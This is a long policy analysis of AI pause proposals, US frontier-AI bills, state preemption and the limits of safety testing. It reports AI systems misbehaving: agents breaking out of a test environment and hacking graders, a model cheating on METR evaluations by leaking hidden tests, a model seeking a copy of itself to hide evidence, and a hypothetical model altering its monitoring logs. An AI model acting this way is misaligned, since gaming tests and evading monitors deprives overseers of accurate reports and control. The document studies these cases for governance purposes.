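The FRONTIER Act would in effect allow a conditional pause for one company or one model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. It would take effect when the company received it and last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis and would last 90 days, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding each time to extend it.

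Section 8 would create this power and make it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that wanted a model offline for that reason could no longer achieve this by pressing the company in private. It could still use export controls of the kind that took Anthropic's models offline in 2026 if it relied on another ground, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. Officials with a choice of grounds might well pick the one that requires fewer procedures.

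The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would instead have the Homeland Security secretary decide when to shut down, slow or suppress a model, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the Commerce secretary, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. The possible triggers include at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, loss of control, and attempts by a model to conceal its capabilities or evade a shutdown. *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, also from Lieu's office, quotes the argument that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

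These triggers are lower than the FRONTIER Act's 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Kill Switch Act's figures also cover harm that a model has already caused, while the FRONTIER Act's cover the risk of future harm. The trigger for hiding capabilities could be very broad because existing models already deceive people, so a lot would depend on the secretary's judgment.

The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both as they stand. Under Section 8, no other law authorises such a restriction unless it expressly mentions Section 8. Unless Lieu and Moran add that reference, a company could argue that the Homeland Security secretary has no power to act against an imminent catastrophic risk.

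None of these powers requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Anthropic published a framework in June 2026 based on aviation regulation, in which authorities certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers and can ground a fleet when they find a fault. The FRONTIER Act has an equivalent of grounding but not of certification. Registration comes closest to certification, since a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts rather than the model's safety.

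Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, are working on another bill, the SAFE AI Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the month's developments in Congress. The three have released an outline, but companies can't know exactly what the law would require until the statutory text is written.

### How preemption works

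American states can regulate AI companies unless federal law stops them. Congress can say in a statute which state rules it displaces. A state rule also gives way if a court finds that it conflicts with a federal one, even if Congress never mentioned that state rule.

The Trump administration has tried to reach the same result without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these attempts. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules impliedly preempt state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties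 group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. No court settled the question in Colorado's case, because the state replaced its law with a milder one before any judge ruled on the lawsuits against it.

Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have used a broad statute to block state laws related to AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft.

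Section 9(b) of the July bill is narrower. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. Whistleblower protection is also outside the three areas, so that part of SB 53 would probably survive.

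A court would probably read Section 9(b) as covering existing state laws such as SB 53. The word "new" is ambiguous and might limit the section to laws passed after the federal one, but the section also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Section 9(b) in the July text has no end date, so it would bind the states until Congress changed the law.

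The July version is worse for safety than it looks because of its timing. Section 9(b) would apply from the day of enactment, but the federal duty to publish a framework would start a year later, and the duty to hire a verifier later still. California would therefore have to stop enforcing its own rule on frameworks a year before a federal rule replaced it.

On 19 November Trahan's office released a new section-by-section summary that replaces Section 9(b) with floor preemption, under which federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full revised text was unpublished at the end of November. Lau and colleagues summarise a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. Politico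 also reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

A bill that failed in Utah shows how the two clauses differ. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes Fiefia's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have required a child protection plan from developers of popular chatbots that children might use. Section 9(b) would block the safety plans and incident reports but allow the child protection plan. A floor with the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would override Utah's weaker 15-day deadline. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill, and if the new version set a 24-hour deadline, the floor would leave it in place. But a floor would not protect the bill from political opposition like the White House's,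 which wrote that it was "categorically opposed" before the bill failed in the Utah Senate.

Deciding which law is more protective will often be harder. A state might demand reports within 24 hours but define an incident so narrowly that companies rarely have to report anything. A judge would uphold that law if he or she compared only the deadlines, but might strike it down after comparing the whole reporting systems. The new text will have to specify how courts make the comparison, or companies and states will spend years litigating it.

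Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants a single national approach. He told the December panel that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of some states. This is a fair concern about AI rules in general, but it applies less to frontier standards, whose strictest requirements cover only companies with billions in revenue. His association also estimates the federal savings from preemption at about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that depends on its own assumptions about how much faster firms would adopt AI.

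EPIC's director, Alan Butler, told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. A federal floor would give the most demanding state a good deal of influence over the whole country, because a company that trains one model for all fifty states would find it simpler to meet the strictest rule everywhere than to run a separate safety programme for each state.

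### One model under the revised bill

Suppose Congress passes the revised bill, the final text keeps the July procedures, and licensed verifiers are operating. A very large developer wants to train a model with 5×10²⁶ operations. It has registered, published its framework and hired a verifier, so it can start at once without an official's approval. If older models do much of the research for the new one, the November changes would require the company to disclose this and let auditors examine it.

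Training ends in June, and the company sets the model to work on its own code before any public release. The bill requires the company to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from this internal use, normally every three months. On 1 September the verifier concludes that the model has been altering the logs that staff use to monitor it. If this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, it is a critical safety incident, and the company must report it within 72 hours of learning of it.

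The next step depends on how urgent the verifier thinks the danger is. If its earlier assessment no longer holds but no catastrophe is imminent, it must send a supplemental report with recommended corrections to the company and the Under Secretary by 8 September. The company has until 15 September to describe what it will do. The verifier then has another week to judge whether that is adequate, and the company must file both documents with the Under Secretary by 29 September. The model can stay in use throughout those four weeks. The July text penalizes a company for answering late or misleadingly, but does not itself require it to make the corrections, although the Under Secretary could do so by rule.

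If the verifier decides that a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce by 4 September. The Secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if there is no time. Suppose the company receives a provisional order on 6 September that bans all internal use of the model until the company installs monitoring that the model cannot alter. The company could not get round the order by fine-tuning the model or training a new one largely on its outputs. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

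The company has until 16 September to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the company files on the last day, the Secretary can take until 16 October to decide. The provisional order lapses on 21 October, so the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the company could switch the model back on. No court can intervene before there is a final order unless the company claims the law itself is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, a federal court in Washington can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

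Once the new monitoring works, the company can apply to have the order lifted. The Secretary must answer within 14 days and must agree if the company has met the order's conditions.

The Secretary could have trouble with the evidence at every stage. Altered logs show that the model can evade oversight, but the Secretary has to find a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company would reply that its model had tampered with some files and hurt nobody. Under the Kill Switch Act, evading oversight might be enough by itself if the Secretary treated it as a loss of control.

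## Would a pause make advanced AI safer?

The main argument for a pause is that it would give safety research time to catch up. It has four steps:

1. Nobody yet knows how to control AI systems that are much more capable than people.
2. If people lost control of such a system, they might never get it back.
3. AI is becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to control it.
4. With more time, researchers could close the gap.

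If all four claims are true, governments have a strong reason to stop frontier development until the research is ready. Advocates usually argue for the first three and assume the fourth, but a pause is justified only if researchers can use the time.

Katja Grace made an early case for slowing AI development in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She observed that people who feared AI were willing to try designing a perfectly safe superintelligence, but thought it too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She saw no reason to assume the second task was harder. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

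### Is safety research really behind?

In 2023, Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 well. Users could trick it into saying harmful things, but she argued that this didn't show bad intentions, since people are easy to manipulate too. She was optimistic mainly because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts all those numbers to produce behaviour that scores better. Belrose argued that this would almost surely weaken a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan does nothing to improve the score.

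The Hugging Face break-in suggests a gap in this reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Hacking a grader can raise a score, so training that rewards high scores may reinforce this behavior instead of removing it. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is a forecast, but the break-in is good evidence that developers can't reliably control their current models.

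Some philosophers doubt that anyone will ever be able to control far more powerful systems. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have raised several challenges to the idea that humanity will survive extremely powerful AI by aligning it with human values. If alignment is impossible, more time for research won't help, which is a reason for a permanent ban instead of a pause.

People on both sides accept that some failures could be irreversible. Belrose cites Nate Soares of MIRI, who compares advanced AI to a space probe that engineers may be unable to fix after launch. She agrees with him about a "fast takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable, and thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from that scenario. If each generation is only slightly better than the last, developers can correct their mistakes with help from older systems they have already tested.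 In 2023 she expected gradual progress by default. Amodei now says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. If he is right, the sudden jump Belrose feared could happen without any pause.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking (2026)* challenges the leading arguments that AI threatens human existence. Instrumental convergence is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei also called this way of thinking overly theoretical in an earlier essay. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises that essay in *Full speed ahead!*, arguing that if Amodei's years in the laboratory have taught him why the theory is wrong, he owes the public the reasons. Uncertainty about the theory is a weak argument for carrying on when the possible harm is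 permanent. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of causing human extinction.

The claim that capabilities are advancing faster than safety is hard to test, because only capabilities have a good measure. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Belrose questions whether work on safety and work on capabilities can be separated. The techniques that taught language models to follow instructions made them both safer and more useful, so she fears that stopping capabilities work would also stop much of the work on alignment.

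### What could researchers do without stronger models?

Belrose thinks something like a pause has already happened and that it went badly. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. MIRI, which led much of this work, has since said that its efforts failed. Belrose expects another pause to bring a second "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would survive because nobody could test them.

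Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive much, so he compares studying their alignment risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" for research. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

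This answers Belrose well, because the behaviour that worries people now exists in models that companies can study. During a pause, researchers could reproduce the Hugging Face break-in in a sealed system and find which changes to training prevent it. They could build monitoring that a model can't alter, look inside models for signs of deception, and develop the evaluation methods and train the assessors that mandatory standards would need. None of this requires a larger model. There would still be serious doubt about whether a technique that works on today's systems will work on much more capable ones.

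A pause would also free computing power for safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that normally spends half its compute on capability research and 5% on safety. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. By the end, the monthly risk of losing control would be 57 times Gan's limit of roughly 1% unless safety research had reduced it. Reducing the risk to that limit means halving it almost six times, which would take about 17 months, or 2.9 months per halving, if the company put all its compute into safety. If safety research were half as productive, the reduction would take nearly three years.

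In Gan's model, delaying development by up to a year and putting all compute into safety first could cut the total risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. This holds even if safety research is somewhat less productive than he assumes in his central case. However, his main inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rather than measurements. The model is most useful for showing how much the benefit of a pause depends on the productivity of safety research. If that productivity is close to zero, even a long pause achieves little.

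Whether a pause improves safety also depends on when it happens. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects the most valuable research to happen once developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI) but have not yet deployed it widely. They could then study that system and use it to help with the research. He predicts a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, followed by perhaps a year of fast progress and then much slower gains. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and pausing near the end. Pausing too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered more. Grace had already considered this argument and thought it could go either way.

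Bostrom's plan requires a company to keep a very dangerous system under control while studying it. But OpenAI's agents broke out during testing before any release, the stage at which Bostrom wants to slow down. Gan distinguishes the risk of each step to a stronger model from the risk of each month of running an existing one. A pause removes only the risk of the next step. An early pause would therefore leave weaker and safer models running, but researchers would learn less from them. It would also spare governments from having to recognise the last safe moment to stop, which they could easily miss if AI were improving itself.

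Grace adds that time is useful for more than research, because relations between countries and public opinion also change. Public opinion shifted within weeks as the pandemic approached in February 2020. A one-year delay might therefore make it easier to get a second year.

Amodei wants AI progress to slow rather than stop. In a follow-up essay that thezvi reviews, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. Thezvi complains that Amodei does not say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it applied to everyone. The complaint is fair, because researchers could use an extra year in much the same way whether companies slowed down or stopped.

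### How large would the jump be afterwards?

A pause on training doesn't stop chips and methods from improving, so when it ends, companies can use all the accumulated improvements at once. This is called an overhang, and Belrose fears it would cause the fast takeoff she considers most dangerous.

The size of the jump can be estimated from the growth in training compute and the improvement in methods. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If better methods also make each unit of compute three times as effective every year, which is well within the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, the effective compute behind the best model grows 15-fold in a year. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold improvement in methods, it grows 50-fold.

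If large runs stop for a year and these rates continue, the first run afterwards would have 15 or 50 times the effective compute of the last run before the pause. This jump would only bring the company back to the old trend, because a run that starts on the day the pause ends uses the chips and methods the company would have had that day without a pause. The company can't save the chip time it left unused during the pause.

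A cap on chip production would make the jump smaller. Assuming the stock of chips grows as fast as training compute, factories would be adding about 1.6 times the existing stock each year at the moment of the cap. If they stayed at that output, the stock would grow 2.6-fold over the next year instead of fivefold.

| What happens during the one-year pause | Jump if methods improve threefold | Jump if methods improve tenfold | Position when training resumes |
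|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods both improve at current rates | 15 times | 50 times | On the old trend |
| Chip factories stay at their current output | 8 times | 26 times | 2 to 3 months behind the old trend |
| Chip production stops | 3 times | 10 times | 5 to 7 months behind the old trend |

These figures probably overstate how fast chips accumulate, because companies have also increased training compute by running chips for longer and using more of them for each model. If so, a cap on production would make less difference than the table suggests.

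The actual jump would probably be smaller even without a cap, because companies would miss a year of lessons from large runs, they would have no stronger models to help with research, and investors would have less reason to fund new data centres. But a company rushing to get ahead could pass the old trend by moving chips from serving customers to training. Doubling the share of its chips used in one run would put it two or three months ahead.

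Belrose's objection still applies in a weaker form. A year of progress would arrive in one step, without a chance to learn from the models in between. Governments could address this by raising the training limit gradually. On the old trend, effective compute grows about 25% a month, assuming the threefold figure for methods. If the limit allowed the same growth after the pause, companies would stay a year behind the trend and would still build the intermediate models. For companies to catch up within a year, the limit would have to allow growth of 57% a month.

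Gan's results depend on a similar gradual restart. Because compute quadruples each year in his model, a company that starts a year late can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. Belrose expects real governments to end a pause hastily instead, which is a good reason to write the steps of the restart into the law that starts the pause.

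The objection becomes much stronger as a pause gets longer. Belrose cites figures showing that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar buys about a third more after one year, 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. A pause that long would also need limits on chips and research, which MIRI's draft agreement includes.

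### What would people lose by waiting?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could eventually prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would raise that to 1,400. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

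The more useful version of the model asks how long to wait. Every year of waiting lets safety research reduce the risk of catastrophe, but some people die of other causes first. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

Here p is the initial risk, r is the continuous yearly rate at which research reduces it, m is today's death rate (1/40 a year) and n is the death rate after a success (1/1,400 a year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help. The formula gives these results:

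| How much the risk falls each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1% | None | None |

In Bostrom's framework, the case for a pause also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If researchers could halve a 50% risk every year, people alive today would gain from waiting almost four years, by which time the risk would be about 3%. If research barely reduced the risk, they would do better under the model to accept the 50% risk immediately. These waits begin when superintelligence is ready to launch, so they don't directly show how long to stop training today's models.

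Haggstrom objects that the model counts only people who are already alive, although human extinction would also prevent every future generation. The model also assumes people would trade a large risk of dying soon for a chance at a very long life, an offer Haggstrom thinks most would find absurd. His third objection is that it ignores consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A commenter on the paper added that the same arithmetic would make it acceptable to kill 97% of humanity for certain if the remaining 3% then lived for 1,400 years.

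Bostrom says that he left future generations for later work and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. That omission matters a great deal. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes giving extinction so much moral weight that almost any delay would be worthwhile. But someone can reject that extreme view and still care whether there are any people in 200 years.

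A one-year pause would also lead to far fewer than 62 million deaths. Bostrom himself notes that new treatments need clinical trials and time to reach the whole world. Grace adds that narrower AI systems could still advance medicine, including research on ageing. Even so, caution can do terrible harm. One of Grace's own examples of restraint is the American drug regulator's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which she says lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year.

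The economic cost depends on what a pause forbids. Gan estimates that if a company put every spare chip into safety, customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two. Under the main pause proposals, customers could mostly keep using existing models, so they would lose much less. AI companies and their investors would lose the most.

### Who would enforce it, and what would they miss?

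Belrose thinks governments are unlikely ever to agree on a global pause, and that one would do more harm than good if they did. She argues that any authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could become a permanent tyranny. Bostrom shares this worry and adds that a pause with an exemption for national security would move AI into the military, where there is less public oversight and a leader could use it to seize power.

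These dangers are real, but developing superintelligence without a pause could also concentrate power in whichever company or government controlled it first. Grace also thinks people overestimate how much central control a halt requires. Countries with quite different cultures have largely refrained from cloning humans, even though no world government forces them to, and shared norms could help restrain AI development to some extent too. That is encouraging, though no country expects human cloning to give it a decisive military advantage.

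A temporary pause can also become permanent. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, divides past moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as scientists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and those that became lasting bans. He thinks a brief pause on AI would be much better than an indefinite one, and that campaigning for a pause without a clear limit makes an indefinite one more likely. Grace finds it hard to believe that AI research would never restart. A fixed end date would reduce this danger, but it might force development to resume before safety research was ready.

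Some work would continue in secret. Belrose predicts that illegal laboratories in countries that paused would rent computing power abroad, and that the least careful researchers would join laboratories in countries without a pause. The remaining projects might then be more reckless than the ones the pause stopped. If the pause were global, though, secret projects would be much smaller at first. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in six months would take about 13,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed, and a cluster of that size is difficult to hide.

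Evading a pause becomes easier as training methods improve. If efficiency rose threefold a year, about 1,400 chips could train an equally capable model after two years. At Ho's best guess for the rate, it would take only about 130, which inspectors could easily miss. To keep the pause effective, a government would have to inspect ever smaller clusters or restrict research itself, and either would bring it closer to the kind of power Belrose fears. A pause of a year or two could rely mostly on monitoring large data centres, but one lasting decades would have to monitor or restrict much more ordinary research and computing.

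## Would standards prevent the harms a pause is meant to prevent?

Governments that can't enforce a pause could still make companies fix the failures they already know about. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because the company's test environment failed to contain them, and a regulator can write rules for test environments without deciding whether anyone could control a superintelligence. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, blame badly designed experiments for that break-in and for attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. They cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which experiments went wrong. thezvi, who considers Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's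 systems in practice.

Legislators can also tighten standards as they learn more. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required little more than disclosure. *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June 2026, when he published that essay, Amodei wanted mandatory tests and a government power to block releases. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But rules can come late, and in June Amodei worried that governments' early measures were at least a year behind the technology.

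Under standards, people keep getting new models for medicine, science and ordinary work. A company that can't sell a model without evidence of safety also has a financial reason to produce that evidence.

Pause supporters also have a reason to want standards. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI will take years to build, so work on them can't wait until such AI exists. Even if the standards turn out to be too weak, a government that had spent three years licensing auditors and collecting incident reports could enforce a pause much better than one that started with nothing.

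### How a test is supposed to prevent harm

Suppose a law is meant to stop companies from releasing models that could shut down a hospital's computers. Someone has to design a test for that danger, such as a set of simulated networks for the model to attack, and decide how many successful attacks are too many. Testers must then get the model's best performance by giving it good tools and plenty of time, and by switching off the safeguards that make it refuse. They compare the result with the limit and judge whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. They report their findings to someone with the power to act, who must order a fix or a delay before anyone uses the model in an attack.

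The test prevents harm only if all five steps work. If each worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole process would work about six times out of ten. Repeated tests by different teams would improve those odds, but only if the teams didn't tend to miss the same problems.

### What if the model cheats?

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its usual metric, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

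| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. METR also has only five tasks, out of 228, that are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

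If a law required government approval for any model with a time horizon above 16 hours, Sol would need no approval under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, but would need it under either of the other methods. Sol's developer would therefore argue for the standard method. That method makes sense for research, but it would work badly as a legal test, because a model that cheats more gets a lower score and could escape regulation as a result.

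The margins of error are also so wide that a legislature's decision about who has the burden of proof would matter more than the number of hours it wrote into the law. If the government had to show that the whole confidence interval lay above 16 hours, it would fail with either of METR's intervals, which start at 5 and 13 hours. If the company had to show that the whole interval lay below 16 hours, it would fail too.

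METR still judged, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. A law could rely on such expert judgment, as the FRONTIER Act would. But a company could challenge a judgment in court more easily than a clear measurement, and outsiders would struggle to check a judgment that rested on the company's own figures.

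Better tests would help, but Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even agreeing on terms can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

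Compute thresholds avoid most of this problem because inspectors can count the operations used in training regardless of how the model behaves in a test. They are a sensible way to decide which models to examine, but not a substitute for examining them.

### What does a good result prove?

A model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents that included the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

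METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches its model cheating would probably also catch more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because its developers might have fixed the problem or the model might have learned to hide it. METR says a traditional test before release can't tell which happened, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

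If a law makes release depend on passing a test, a company whose model fails can retrain it until it passes, and the retraining may remove the bad behaviour or only the visible signs of it. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. A legal standard could ban such training and let evaluators examine how a company trained its model as well as the finished model.

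Safety tests may not prevent harm if an AI model behaves safely only while being tested. Car regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers discovered the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, and the European Union later added road tests to its rules. Regulators could likewise require companies to monitor AI models in everyday use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, so investigators could find the code and prosecute the people responsible. An AI model might learn to evade tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably detect this by looking inside the model.

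### Who does the auditor work for?

METR evaluated Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR says it understood this review to cover only confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

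Companies also assess the risks of their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the company's own thresholds to classify Sol as high risk in cyber-security and biology but below that level in AI self-improvement. Anthropic publishes risk reports that run to hundreds of pages, but Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

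Amodei's remedy is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, he writes, so evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply to join the company. If they earn as much as its staff, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. His concern is reasonable even if everyone involved is honest, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be generous in borderline cases.

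### What if the harm comes first?

Tests before release come too late for accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The duty to report such accidents is also uneven. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, while recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be poorly equipped for incidents of this kind. Reporting can prevent another break-in, but it can't undo irreversible harm from the first.

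Officials may also learn of a danger in time and still be unable to act. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, to examine the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. That would be a clear improvement, since companies would no longer gain from an overworked regulator.

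Anthropic's draft bill, which it has shared privately with members of Congress, would let the government block models, but officials would find that power hard to use. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and meet about the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. No incident the companies have disclosed has done that much harm, so officials would have the same trouble with evidence as under that Act, but would have to make their case to a judge from the start.

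Without such a law, the government has sometimes moved faster, as with the export controls on Anthropic's models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says that informal negotiations ended those restrictions. A private deal can stop a model quickly, but it gives outsiders no standard for judging whether the model was safe to bring back.

### Why are aircraft and drugs easier to regulate?

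Anthropic's June framework borrows from aviation regulation. Amodei also compares AI to drugs, which are also useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly.

Aviation and drug regulators can define what they mean by safe. Aviation regulators expect any catastrophic failure on a large passenger aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support that figure because they know how often parts fail, can load a wing until it breaks, and have decades of accident investigations to learn from. Drug regulators accept some harm if the benefits outweigh it, and they measure both by comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't.

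A legislature could demand that the chance of losing control of a frontier model stay below one in a billion, but no evaluator yet knows how to estimate that chance. Engineers can't calculate it from the reliability of a model's parts, as they can for an aircraft, and a model, unlike a wing, may behave differently when it is being tested. Aviation also became safer because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed the next aircraft. If losing control of an AI system were permanent, developers would have no chance to fix the problem in a later model.

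Supporters of standards can reply that early aviation and drug rules also came before much of the science, and that the duty to prove safety pushed companies to develop it. They are probably right about the incentive, but the science took decades, and AI companies replace their best models within months. Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process. If approving an AI model took nearly that long, the approval system would amount to a pause.

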